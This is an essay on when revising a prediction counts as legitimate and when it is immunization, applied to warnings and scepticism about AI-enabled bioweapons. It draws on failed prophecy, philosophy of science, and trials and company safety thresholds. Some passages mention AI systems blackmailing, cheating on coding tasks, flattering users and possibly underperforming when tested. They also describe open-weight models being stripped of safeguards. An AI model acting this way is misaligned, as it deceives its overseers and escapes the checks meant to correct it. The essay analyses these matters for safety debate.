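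But this difference is smaller than it looks, because most prominent AI warnings contain words like "could" and "potentially" instead of numbers. Balch and colleagues found that Jensen and Chase also became vaguer with experience. From 1993 they issued disclaimers before the predicted date, and Chase said of one predicted bombing that he didn't care whether it came that day or the next year. Vague language can express honest uncertainty or protect the speaker from embarrassment, and listeners usually can't tell which.

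The strongest difference is that people who worry about AI and biology have funded experiments that could count against their concerns, and have published the results when they did. RAND's 2024 planning study and Active Site's laboratory trial are examples. The nearest religious equivalent is Miller's admission that he was wrong, which came only after everybody knew his prediction had failed.

SecureBio and RAND later concluded that the mid-2025 models had given the novices bad advice. This is a "not yet" explanation found after the fact, similar in form to the shelter group's rereading of its prophecies. But the researchers checked their explanation against the participants' notebooks, and repeating the trial with newer models could produce evidence against it.

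People can publish an unwelcome result without changing their minds because of it. Tetlock's specialists knew that their forecasts had failed, but they differed in how much they lowered their confidence. Few people who warn about AI misuse have published their confidence both before and after an unwelcome result, so it is usually hard to tell how much their views changed.

A critic can infer less than it may seem from the likeness between "not yet" and the excuses of a failed prophet, because people whose warnings are true also say "not yet" until the event happens. Epidemiologists warned of a severe pandemic for years before 2020, and after each year without one they could correctly say that it had not come yet. Suppose that after a missed date, 90% of people with false warnings say "not yet", and so do 80% of people with true ones. Someone who thought a warning had a 50% chance of being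 true should lower that only to 47% on hearing those words. The missed date itself may be much stronger evidence against the warning.

We can't use studies of failed prophecy to estimate how often warnings come true, since researchers chose the cases because the prophecies had failed. A critic who says AI warners are doubling down like Martin's followers is relying on the part of the story that the archival records contradict. Most of the groups Kelly reviewed broke up soon after their first missed date, and the AI warners' movement would have done the same if it were like them.

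The likeness weakens an argument that defenders sometimes find persuasive, that serious people still believe the warning after years without an attack. Jensen still believed after fifteen years of failed dates. Kelly found that groups fare better after a failed prophecy if they based it on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible rather than on one person's revelations. The Millerites relied on the Bible, but their prediction that Christ would return in 1844 was wrong. A belief can outlast a missed date because many people respect its source, so its survival is poor evidence that it is true.

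## Do sceptics of AI misuse defer in the same way?

Sceptics can also protect a view from evidence. Suppose someone says that a model's high score on a biology test proves little until a trial shows that the model helps real users. When a trial shows that it helps them with written tasks, she says that only laboratory work counts. When beginners succeed in a laboratory with the model's help, she points out that nobody has carried out an attack. If she raises each demand only after researchers have met the previous one, she is deferring just as much as a person who keeps saying that the next model will be the dangerous one. But if three different people each made one of these demands, none of them has changed position.

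### Who asked for what, and when

In November 2023, *Propaganda or Science* reviewed the biological evidence cited in a GovAI policy paper about publishing highly capable models for anyone to download. The reviewer began by saying that researchers should show both that a model gives people information they can't easily get elsewhere and that lacking this information is a significant obstacle to making a biological weapon. The reviewer illustrated the second condition with the atomic bomb, for which refined uranium is probably harder to get than knowledge of the physics.

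One person therefore asked for a comparison with the internet and for evidence about the steps beyond information at the same time. RAND and OpenAI published trials with an internet-only group two months later, so the request for evidence about further steps was not a response to their results.

To illustrate it, the reviewer supposed that knowledge made up only 0.1% of the difficulty, so a chatbot could remove no more than that. This adds the obstacles together, but an attacker has to get past all of them, so the chances multiply. If he has a 10% chance of working out what to do and a one-in-a-thousand chance of managing everything else, his overall chance is one in 10,000. A chatbot that raises the 10% to 50% makes him five times as likely to succeed, although his chance is still only one in 2,000. Hard practical steps are a good reason to expect few successful attacks, but they don't show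 that AI would make little difference to the number.

Other sceptics also made their demands all at once. In September 2024 Lentzos and colleagues argued that much of the information a chatbot provides was already online and that information alone is not enough to make a weapon. Three months later Peppin and colleagues asked in a single paper for comparisons with the internet, realistic trials, and studies of the whole chain from intention to release. Four months before SecureBio published its virology test, they warned against relying solely on tests of a model's biological abilities. They also asked about laboratory work more than a year before the results of the Active Site trial came out.

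Peppin and colleagues point out that OpenAI itself cautioned in its January 2024 study that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat. Sceptics therefore did not invent the demand for laboratory evidence to escape an awkward result.

None of these sceptics has dismissed a successful laboratory trial on the grounds that no attack followed. They have had little occasion to, because the Active Site trial found no significant overall benefit. Steph Batalis came closest in February 2026, when she told Transformer, "Having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon." But she was explaining why skilled people rarely carry out attacks, and she did not say a laboratory result would be irrelevant.

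Her point limits how far such a result should move a sceptic. A sceptic might consider 100 scenarios equally likely. In 60, AI can't get beginners through the laboratory work. In 30, it can, but hardly anyone wants to use the ability to kill. In the other 10, it can and some people do want to, so attacks increase. She is therefore 90% sure that attacks won't increase. If a trial then shows that AI can get beginners through the work, only the last 40 scenarios remain. Attacks don't increase in 30 of them, so she should now be 75% sure, and she can still reasonably expect no increase. But if she stays at 90% and says that motive was the real barrier all along, she has swapped one explanation for another, like a warner who attributes the lack of attacks to weak models one year and to safeguards the next.

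In 2024 the sceptic Hailey Wingo and her co-authors thought AI "in its current configurations" was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons in the next few years. In 2026 she told Transformer she worried that current systems could suggest where crowds gather and where pathogens spread most easily. She thought this might be a bigger near-term risk than help with designing a weapon. The two statements are compatible, and she did not withdraw the earlier one, but she was hardly raising the standard of proof to avoid a conclusion.

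Someone following the whole debate may still feel that sceptics keep changing what would convince them. Transformer recalls that early scepticism rested on the idea that chatbots could tell people nothing they couldn't find with a search engine, whereas the experts it interviewed in 2026 talked about hands-on skill, motive and logistics. When researchers answer one sceptic's objection, that sceptic may stop writing about it while a different sceptic raises another. Someone who warns about misuse and has answered five objections from five people will naturally feel that nothing could satisfy her critics. But to show that a particular critic is deferring, she has to find statements by that critic from before and after a result.

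### The same check on people who warn

Two 2023 papers by a team that included the biologist Kevin Esvelt come closer to this pattern. The first, which described the exercise with students planning an attack, did not compare chatbots with the internet. In the second, people with some training in biology investigated how someone might obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They used Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download, in both its ordinary form and a version that the team had stripped of its safeguards and trained further on virology. They found several of the necessary steps but not all of them. This study also had no group that used the internet alone.

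The team anticipated the objection. It wrote that "current – and especially future" models make complex subjects quicker to understand, not that they provide information people can't get elsewhere. *Propaganda or Science* argued that, in that case, the experiment had little to do with the conclusion, because it didn't measure how much easier the model made the task or what later models would do.

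Critics also pointed out that the team had trained the model on publicly available papers, so the danger might lie in the papers. The team revised its text to say that the model had learned nothing from the extra training and behaved much like a model that had only lost its safeguards. According to the reviewer, the team reported no experiment comparing the two models. The new statement may well be true, but the team added it after an objection and gave readers no way to check it. This changed an auxiliary hypothesis to protect the central claim.

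The reviewer was less fair to GovAI. *Propaganda or Science* describes the policy paper as arguing for a ban on powerful open models, but readers replied that it did not recommend banning existing ones. The GovAI researchers wrote in a footnote that they were not claiming existing models were already too risky and were making no prediction about the next generation. They therefore deferred nothing, but they also made no forecast that later events could test.

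The companies' records contain more examples of one speaker returning to the same question. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices in both February and December 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons two weeks before announcing that Mythos 5 had not crossed it. Warners look worse than sceptics by this check, but they have also had more chances to contradict themselves, because a company publishes a long document with almost every new model, while most of the sceptics discussed here wrote about the subject once or twice.

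### A charge made about a different danger

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could refute. It concerns misalignment, where an AI system has goals that its makers did not intend, rather than misuse by people. The paper replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, who are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about advanced AI. They argue that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will develop preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

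Barnett and colleagues agreed that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence, and asked instead for predictions about earlier systems. If the theory makes none, they wrote, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour by today's models as weak evidence about the models' real motives. By that reasoning, they said, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

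Barnett and colleagues then argued that evidence counts against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed six kinds of bad behaviour by AI systems, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery, as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues replied that all six are recognisably human. They added that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, the behaviour the theory would most naturally predict.

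A theory that makes no predictions about today's systems can't also have failed a test on them. The two complaints are compatible only if one concerns a natural version of the theory, which predicts visible plotting and has done badly, and the other concerns a more guarded version, which predicts nothing until the end. If Yudkowsky and Soares had retreated from the first version to the second, that would be immunization. To show this retreat, Barnett and colleagues would need to quote an earlier prediction that weak systems would visibly plot, and they don't.

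S.K., a commenter on the essay, disputed that the bad behaviour was human. The examples included a version of ChatGPT that wrote obsessively about spirals, and Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after its developer wrote a faulty instruction. Neither side had said beforehand how to tell an alien drive from a human one, so each could fit the same incidents to its own view.

S.K. replied to the point about missing plots that no known model can survive independently or take over, and that a model may not try to escape if it doesn't believe it can. This is a "not yet" explanation, and like those about misuse, it needs a test, named in advance, that would show when a model has the ability.

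Another reader replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI. The reader argued that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the worst behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The reader also complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial. This complaint accuses sceptics of deferral, but the reader did not name one who had asked for an experiment and then rejected it.

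Another reader found the arguments reasonable but did not trust the people making them. All three run Mechanize, an AI company whose stated long-term goal is to enable "the automation of all valuable work in the economy". Barnett acknowledged that he stood to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky did, but said he had been publishing his scepticism since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. Other readers pointed out that MIRI depends on donors who fear AI. Money could bias either side, but knowing who profits doesn't help us judge whether a theory makes predictions.

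### If both sides expect the same thing

Yudkowsky's defenders have also argued that the charge of unfalsifiability applies equally to his critics. If two people expect the same observations until the predicted catastrophe, nothing they observe before then can show which of them is right.

Suppose two engineers agree that a bridge will carry cars, but one thinks it will collapse under the first train and the other thinks it will hold. Years of safe car journeys favour neither view. Neither prediction can be tested until a train comes, so the second engineer can't dismiss the first one's view as untestable without admitting the same of her own.

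This is right about the evidence available before the train, but it leaves out a difference in how the two claims can be refuted. If the first engineer says only that some train will bring the bridge down one day, his claim is as unfalsifiable as an undated misuse warning, whereas a single collapse would refute his colleague.

The reasons for predicting an event may also imply that something else will happen earlier. An engineer who expects a collapse because the steel is weak should expect to find cracks first. Barnett and colleagues are in effect asking Yudkowsky and Soares for similar early evidence. Defenders can answer that people sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps, as when a beginner knows she will lose to a chess champion but can't guess his moves. But she knows this because champions have beaten many beginners, and there is no comparable record for superintelligent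 AI.

Even when two views make the same predictions, one may have much better arguments. But the less evidence people can gather beforehand, the harder it is to justify near-certainty in either direction. S.K. argued that a 20% chance of AI killing everyone would be reason enough not to build it, even if the alternative was a utopia. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim than the one in the book's title.

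### What carries over to misuse

Barnett and colleagues' demand for earlier predictions is easier to meet for misuse, because evidence can arrive before a catastrophe does. Someone who says that chatbots will help beginners make weapons should expect beginners with chatbots to do better than those without in harmless laboratory trials, while someone who disagrees should expect little difference. Their predictions can differ even if both expect no attack that year.

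In 2023, the reviewer could fairly complain that the research behind the GovAI paper couldn't have shown that open models were safe, because an experiment with no comparison group can't show that a chatbot adds nothing. The one exception was Anthropic's private data, which outsiders couldn't judge. The later trials by RAND, OpenAI and Active Site could have shown that a chatbot adds nothing, so the complaint no longer applies to the field as a whole.

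S.K.'s explanation for the lack of visible plotting applies less well to misuse. An AI that can't take over may have no reason to try, but people often attempt things they can't do. The cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed, even though its lead scientist was a virologist with a PhD. If AI draws more people into such attempts, police should find more abandoned laboratories and seize more plans before anyone succeeds. If they found neither for a long time, that would be stronger evidence against the warning than the absence of successful attacks, although governments might keep some cases secret.

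Counts of blocked accounts are harder to interpret. A company that bans twice as many users for dangerous biology questions may have more dangerous users or a stricter filter. Companies also choose which cases to publish. They could make the figures more useful by applying the same filter to a sample of conversations every year and reporting how many it caught.

Another argument from the misalignment debate does apply partly to misuse. S.K. noted that leading models probably detect when people are testing them, and Transformer reported the same concern about biology tests, where a model's answers may not reflect its real ability. Someone warning about misuse could use this to dismiss any reassuring score, but to do so fairly, they would need some evidence that the model had performed below its ability on that particular test.

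Yudkowsky and Soares also say that people will get only one try at controlling a superintelligence, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Misuse usually leaves survivors and evidence. If an attacker killed ten people with a chatbot's help, investigators could read the conversations and work out what the attacker would have managed without the chatbot.

### What should change a sceptic's mind

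"Sceptic" covers people who make quite different claims, and no single result would count against all of them.

| Sceptical claim | What should count against it | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots add little to the internet | Users with AI do much better than users with only the internet | Found for biology problems on a computer, but not for the main laboratory tasks |
| Hands-on skill will stop beginners even if they have AI | Beginners with current models complete laboratory work far more often than an internet-only group | No significant difference with mid-2025 models; no published repeat with 2026 models |
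| Few people who could attack want to | More attempts or seized plans involving biological weapons | Several plots involving AI, but for conventional violence |
| AI will not increase biological attacks in the next few years | A clear rise in attacks, with evidence that AI contributed | No publicly known mass-casualty attack that AI made possible |

The first claim already looks wrong as a general statement. A sceptic who made it in 2023 should now say that she was wrong about written and computer-based work, even if she still doubts that the advantage extends to the laboratory.

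Of these sceptics, Lentzos and colleagues came closest to making a prediction with a deadline. They argued partly from history, saying that AI resembled genetic engineering and gene synthesis, which had also caused alarm, and that attackers outside governments had so far used only basic methods, such as putting salmonella in salad bars. Nothing publicly known has contradicted their forecast in more than two years. But if attacks are rare, this is weak support, for the same reason that two years without an attack are weak evidence against a warning of one attack a decade.

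The forecast is also hard to prove wrong. It covers AI "in its current configurations", so if attacks increased in 2027, Lentzos and colleagues could reply that they meant the models of 2024. That would be literally correct, and it would use the same assumption about a model's ability that warners use when they say "not yet". The forecast's time frame, "the next few years", also has no fixed end.

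Other sceptics described the kind of study they wanted without saying what result would persuade them. Peppin and colleagues recommended clear controls and realistic conditions, but did not say how large an effect would make them call the risk serious. The reviewer in *Propaganda or Science* argued that even real uplift would not settle whether to ban open models, because their benefits might outweigh the harm. If open AI sped up cures for several cancers, the reviewer wrote, that could easily be worth a hundred attacks like the anthrax letters of 2001. A reader replied that past attacks are a poor guide to the worst cases, which could resemble COVID-19 or be far deadlier. They disagreed about how much harm to accept, which a trial of beginners can't settle.

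One supporter of open-source AI, commenting on the review, said they would have to reconsider if AI turned out to help more with bioweapons than with things in general. The commenter called the claim that AI is no use for making bioweapons "ultimately a losing argument", because AI was becoming useful for so many things.

This is a real concession, and it sets a condition, but the condition is the wrong test for danger. If AI tripled productivity in every kind of work, including weapon-making, attackers would be three times as productive and the condition would still not be met. Another reader suggested asking whether a type of model helps attackers more than defenders, which is much closer to what matters for safety. Neither reader said how large the difference would have to be.

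No sceptic discussed here has named in advance a numerical result that would change her mind. Before a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models, a sceptic who thinks the need for hands-on skill will stop beginners could easily say that she will give up that claim if the group with AI completes the cloning task twice as often as the internet group. She could still believe that few people want to use biological weapons, as long as she also said how much of her confidence depends on that view.

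## Where does legitimate updating end and immunization begin?

People who warn about AI misuse and people who doubt the warnings both change their explanations when a result goes against them, and often they should. A failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong, so changing an auxiliary hypothesis is not a fault in itself. The change may correct a mistake or merely protect the central claim, and outsiders often can't tell which.

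### What a failed prediction leaves open

Duhem's best-known example concerned two theories of light, one treating it as a stream of particles and the other as a wave. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault found that light travels faster in air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts Duhem's argument that this result counted against everything Newton and his successors had assumed, including how water acts on the particles, and not against the particle theory alone. Physicists sufficiently committed to the particle theory could have kept it by changing their assumptions about water.

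The Active Site trial left people with the same kind of choice. Someone who expected beginners to do better with AI had assumed that the models' advice was correct, that beginners could understand and act on it, and that the trial was large enough to detect the benefit. When the two groups did about equally well, any of these assumptions could have been wrong.

Quine thought the choice was even wider. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street and sees none may decide that she was wrong about the houses, that she is on a different street, that she doesn't know what brick looks like, or even that she is hallucinating. She can keep any belief "come what may" if she changes enough of the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Quine later came to think that a test applies to a "critical semantic mass" of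 claims and not to the whole of science.

He didn't think all these responses were equally sensible. In his view, people prefer to make the smallest change they can to the beliefs they care about least. This helps explain why "not yet" is so attractive. Deciding that this year's model was too weak is a small change compared with deciding that capable AI doesn't lead to attacks. The preference is reasonable if the central claim has strong support of its own, but it also protects claims without such support.

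Some sociologists of science have concluded that scientists' careers and politics must settle what the evidence cannot. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that such arguments confuse the claim that logic always allows people to save a theory with the stronger claim that every way of saving it is equally reasonable. The stronger claim doesn't follow from anything Duhem showed.

### Neptune and Vulcan

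Le Verrier's two predicted planets show how hard it can be to judge a rescue when somebody first proposes it. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. A random guess along the band of sky where planets move would have had about a one in 180 chance of coming that close.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was shifting 38 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory could explain. He again kept the theory and proposed an unseen mass, this time between Mercury and the Sun.

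Le Verrier himself recognized that a planet at less than half Mercury's distance from the Sun would need to be about as massive as Mercury, and would be brighter. PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't* quotes his view that it "must be unlikely" for such a planet to escape notice during a total eclipse. He therefore preferred a ring of small bodies, until a country doctor named Lescarbault wrote to say he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him in person, believed him, calculated an orbit and named the planet Vulcan.

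Ridpath (2016), in *From the Editor*, introduces a paper by the historians William Sheehan and Tony Misch on the search that followed. Astronomers did not see Vulcan at the eclipses of 1860, 1868 or 1869. In 1878 James Watson and Lewis Swift each reported unknown objects near the eclipsed Sun, but after corrections their positions disagreed so badly that they had seen either four new planets or none. In 1908 the Lick Observatory's cameras recorded 300 stars around the Sun, and astronomers identified every one.

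Le Verrier proposed Neptune and Vulcan for the same reason: the observed orbits of Uranus and Mercury had failed to match predictions, and an unseen planet could explain each mismatch. Astronomers could tell the two proposals apart only because both specified where to look, and they found Neptune but not Vulcan. A believer could have said that Vulcan was too small for the cameras, but a much smaller planet couldn't have moved Mercury enough to explain the anomaly. Someone who explains the absence of predicted misuse by saying that a model was not capable enough can say the same about every later model, unless she states how capable is enough.

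Watson's case shows that a person can be stubborn without immunizing a belief. He was far too confident that Vulcan existed, but he spent his last year, and several thousand dollars of his own money, on a test that could have shown he was wrong: an underground observatory for finding the planet in daylight. He died before it was finished. His successor completed it but never saw a star through it.

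Other astronomers tried to save Newton's theory in different ways. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. This fitted Mercury's orbit, but astronomers found that it gave the wrong motion for the Moon. Hugo von Seeliger later suggested that clouds of fine particles around the Sun were affecting Mercury, which was much harder to check. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit. It also predicted how much the Sun should bend starlight, and British teams confirmed that prediction at an eclipse in 1919.

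### Popper's rule

Popper accepted that a theory's wording alone can't show whether it is open to refutation, because its defenders can always find a way to avoid refutation. He therefore proposed rules for how to treat a theory. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he argues that people should accept a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole theory easier to refute. The Neptune hypothesis passes, because finding no planet where Le Verrier predicted one would have refuted the revised theory.

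Popper's example of a bad rescue was the contraction hypothesis. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, but Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz then supposed that moving objects shrink by exactly the amount needed to hide the effect. Popper complained that this hypothesis had no testable consequences, but later admitted he was wrong after the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed that it had some. It was still less testable than Einstein's special relativity, so Popper kept it as an illustration of "degrees of adhocness".

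Saying only that a model was not capable enough to cause an attack fails Popper's rule, because it rules out nothing that the warning had allowed. The explanation becomes testable if it adds that the model gave beginners wrong advice and that they will do better once the advice is right. A trial in which beginners got good advice and still did no better would contradict it.

Popper had a separate rule for definitions. People may change them, but must then treat the theory as new and test it again. He forbade "surreptitious alterations of usage". By this rule, someone whose AI warnings once used "uplift" to mean "more successful in the laboratory", and now use it to mean "faster at written work", should say so and treat the warning as a new one.

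Popper also allowed scientists to keep a theory and put down to error an odd observation that nobody can repeat, because he thought only a reproducible effect could refute a theory. Sceptics should therefore hesitate to treat a single trial with 153 beginners as conclusive, and people who warn of misuse should be just as cautious about a single alarming result.

### Lakatos on whole research programmes

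The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper's standard was too strict. Astronomers kept Newton's theory for decades after they learned of Mercury's anomaly, and Lakatos thought they were right to, even though the theory turned out to be wrong. He proposed judging a series of theories, which he called a research programme, over time.

In his account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up. Around the core is a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, which they change when predictions fail. Everyone who works in a programme therefore does what critics accuse AI warners of doing. Lakatos asked what the changes achieve:

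- A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of those predictions come true.
- A programme is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing.

Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to correctly predict, decades in advance, when and where a comet would return. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, which had predicted that workers would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially advanced society. When neither happened, Marxists explained this only "after the event". Lakatos was not neutral, since he had worked for Hungary's Communist regime before turning against it, and he wanted a standard that would place Soviet Marxism outside science. But anyone can check whether a Marxist explanation came before or after the event it explained.

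A prediction counts as new in this sense only if rival theories and common knowledge don't already imply it. "The next model will score higher on biology tests" adds very little support to a warning about misuse, because most sceptics expect that too. "Beginners using the next model will complete the cloning task far more often than beginners with only the internet" is a much better prediction, because people who think hands-on skill is the barrier will expect the opposite.

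### The Bayesian objection

If Gershman is right that "ad hoc" is only a label for a hypothesis that has a low prior probability and fits the evidence well, Popper and Lakatos seem to be condemning something that needs no special rule, because a low prior already counts against a hypothesis under Bayes' rule. Timing makes no difference under Bayes' rule, because a hypothesis fits a result equally well whether somebody thought of it before or after the result.

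This objection is largely correct. It explains why Le Verrier could reasonably propose Neptune after seeing the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. An unseen planet was not especially improbable, since William Herschel had discovered Uranus only 65 years earlier. But the Bayesian argument applies to a reasoner whose probabilities are already fixed, and real people often work out their probabilities after seeing the result.

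Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* compares probability to a lump of clay that a person has to divide among the possible outcomes. Putting more on one outcome leaves less for the others, and nobody can move the clay once the outcome is known. Suppose that before the laboratory trial there were ten equally likely reasons why beginners might fail with AI, and one was wrong advice. If they failed, wrong advice had a 10% chance of being the reason. Someone who learns only that they failed, and announces that wrong advice was obviously the reason, is treating that 10% chance as 100%.

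Further evidence can turn a convenient explanation into a good one. Suppose that finding the wrong DNA pieces in many participants' notebooks is nine times as likely if wrong advice was the main cause as it is otherwise. The probability that wrong advice was the main cause then rises from 10% to 50%. Gershman gives a historical example in which blame was tested separately. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants saw flashes of light on a screen, which meant that atoms were giving off particles, but Ernest Rutherford's assistants saw none in a similar experiment. James Chadwick gave good grounds for blaming Pettersson's observers when he showed that they reported just as many flashes when no particles could have been there.

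An explanation made up afterwards can therefore be legitimate, but the probabilities people stated earlier should still determine what they believe now.

### Four checks

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any revision.

1. Does it forbid something that the old version allowed? This comes from Popper and Lakatos.
2. Did its holder state it before the result that it explains? If not, it needs support from other evidence, because nobody can tell how probable she would have thought it.
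3. Did her confidence in the central claim fall by as much as her earlier statements require?
4. Would she accept the same revision from an opponent? Popper advised anyone who criticises a rival theory to try the same criticism on their own.

No single test settles whether a revision is legitimate. Astronomers proposed Neptune after seeing the observations it explained, but the hypothesis would have been very easy to refute if wrong. The Vulcan hypothesis was also easy to refute, and the planet turned out not to exist, so a legitimate revision need not be true. Holding an opponent's evidence to a different standard can also be fair. Gershman describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one on each side, and both groups became more confident in their original views. He notes that this could be rational if they already had reasons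 to suspect researchers of bias.

| Revision | Forbids something new? | Stated beforehand? | Confidence lowered enough? | Acceptable from an opponent? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice from mid-2025 models helps explain why beginners failed (SecureBio and RAND) | Yes, a repeat in which better advice makes no difference | No, but the notebooks support it | Unknown, no figures published | It should be, since a sceptic could re-examine a successful trial in the same way | Legitimate, because a new trial could refute it |
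| Moderately skilled people gain more than novices | Yes, a laboratory trial in which trained biologists gain no more than novices did | Before the laboratory trial, but after weaker studies of novices | Belief in the warning about novices should have fallen; no figures published | Only if sceptics may also choose which users count | Legitimate as a new warning, but not as a defence of the old one |
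| Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons (CB-1 and CB-2) | Partly, because the thresholds are more specific but no exercise result is named that would cross CB-2 | The 2025 split was; the 2026 rewrites came as test results neared the limits | Unknown, no probabilities published | Doubtful for the May 2026 rewording | The split is legitimate; the rewording remains open |
| A threshold counts as reached when tests cannot rule it out | No, it is a rule about what to do | Yes | A quiet year requires almost no change | Yes for precautions, but not as evidence | Legitimate as a precaution; immunization if used as proof and then disowned |
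| The danger lies in genome models | Very little until scientists agree how to measure the danger | Partly, since the worry about novel pathogens dates from 2023 | Only people who made the chatbot warning need to lower their confidence in it | Unclear | Open |
| Only an actual attack should change a sceptic's mind | No, it makes every test result irrelevant | Depends on the sceptic | It should fall after a successful laboratory trial | No, if she objects to warners who dismiss every quiet year | Immunization if she adds it after such a trial; no sceptic discussed here has |
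| The 1954 group's goodness stopped the flood | No | No | No, the message turned the failure into a success | Any rival group could claim the same credit | Immunization |

The first verdict could change. Rodriguez and colleagues counted how many people in the AI group took a workable plan into the laboratory, but we would also want that count for the internet group before blaming the models rather than just the difficulty of the choice. If just as many people without AI chose the wrong pieces, the models failed to help but did not mislead anyone. Even then, the prediction about better models could still be right. If a repeat trial with good advice also found no benefit, anyone who then blamed the wording of the participants' questions would need to support that explanation just as carefully.

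The May 2026 rewording of CB-2 is harder to judge. Anthropic made the change openly but called it a clarification, which implied that nothing needed retesting. Popper's rule for definitions requires a new test when the meaning changes. An internal document from before the change, showing that Anthropic already read the old wording in the new way, would settle the question in its favour. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic corrected the wording or changed it to keep Mythos 5 below the threshold.

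We can test the rule-out standard by asking whether a warner would accept the same reasoning from a sceptic. The sceptic might say that tests cannot rule out that the models are harmless, so developers should remove the safeguards. The warner can fairly refuse, because a needless safeguard does far less harm than a massacre. That is a reason to keep the safeguards, but it gives her no reason to think the models are more dangerous than the sceptic does, and a test's failure to rule something out doesn't support either side's belief.

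The 1954 group's explanation fails because the group gave no way to tell a cancelled flood from one that was never coming. Both would leave the streets dry, and the group named nothing else that would differ. The explanation would have the same flaw if it didn't involve aliens.

### "Not yet" together with "safeguards worked"

The hardest case is a warner who uses both "not yet" and successful safeguards to explain why no attack has happened. Both explanations can be true of different models, but she shouldn't wait to see what happened before choosing between them. If she does, she can say "not yet" when tests show that a model was weak and credit the safeguards when they show that it was strong. An attack would also prove her right, so nothing that happens in a given year could count against her. Yudkowsky, whom Barnett and colleagues later accused of holding a theory that no evidence could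 refute, wrote that a person who is equally good at explaining any story has "zero knowledge".

She can avoid this by assigning probabilities to the possible explanations before the year begins. Suppose she is 70% sure that capable AI leads to attacks. If that is true, she thinks there is a 60% chance that this year's models lack the ability, a 30% chance that they have it but safeguards stop every attempt, and a 10% chance of an attack. Even if she is right, a quiet year has a 90% chance, so seeing one should lower her confidence only from 70% to 68%. The two explanations can legitimately protect her belief this well because she gave each a probability in advance.

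If a trial the following spring shows that the models did have the ability, "not yet" can no longer explain that year. She had given capable models a 40% chance, split into 30% for safeguards working and 10% for an attack, so the chance of a quiet year given capable models was only 75%. If the trial has no other bearing on her central claim, her confidence in it should then be 64%. If she switches to "safeguards worked" but stays at 68%, she is treating the second explanation as though it didn't require her to lower her confidence.

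Guerra's team found that open-weight models are comparable to the leading ones and easy to strip of their safeguards. Someone who says that the leading models are already dangerous, and that only their safeguards have prevented attacks, therefore has to explain why nobody has used an open model instead. One possible answer is that open models still lack some crucial ability, which is a "not yet" claim that researchers can test. Another is that attacks are so rare that a year or two without one means little. The forecaster in the example could not give the second answer, because her figures treated an attack as certain if capable models lacked working safeguards. A year without an attack would therefore refute her central claim. She should have assigned some probability at the start to attacks being rare even under those conditions.

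Someone who warns about AI misuse could therefore say in advance which models, users and periods each explanation covers. They might say that "not yet" applies to beginners using any model released before 2026, that "safeguards worked" applies to later models from the leading companies, and that neither will apply to open models once they pass a named test. Each part needs different evidence. Safeguards can't explain the Active Site result, because the filters were off. To find out whether safeguards work, researchers have to leave them on and count how many people get past them.

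She could later extend "not yet" to models from 2026, but everyone would be able to see that she had changed a boundary she drew herself.

### A boundary of degree

Someone might object that this only replaces a clear line with a vague one. Popper came to treat adhocness as a matter of degree. Lakatos thought a programme could be more or less scientific, and could become less so for a time and then recover. He set no number of failures after which its supporters must give up. If an explanation can be somewhat ad hoc, and confidence can fall by somewhat too little, a determined warner can always say she has not yet gone too far.

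A fixed deadline would be a bad solution. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against more distant ones over a year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and astronomers did not detect the shift until 1838. Until then, his supporters had to say that the instruments were not good enough yet, and they were right. But astronomers had accepted the theory on other grounds long before 1838, and the supporters' explanation implied that better telescopes would find the shift. A warning about AI deserves the same patience only if its other predictions have succeeded.

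Popper also recognised that scientists keep a theory after failed predictions if they have nothing better, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes. People who warn about AI misuse can't rely much on this defence, because a rival explanation is that very few people want to carry out such attacks and that a lack of know-how was never what stopped them. That explanation predicts a year without attacks at least as well as "not yet" does.

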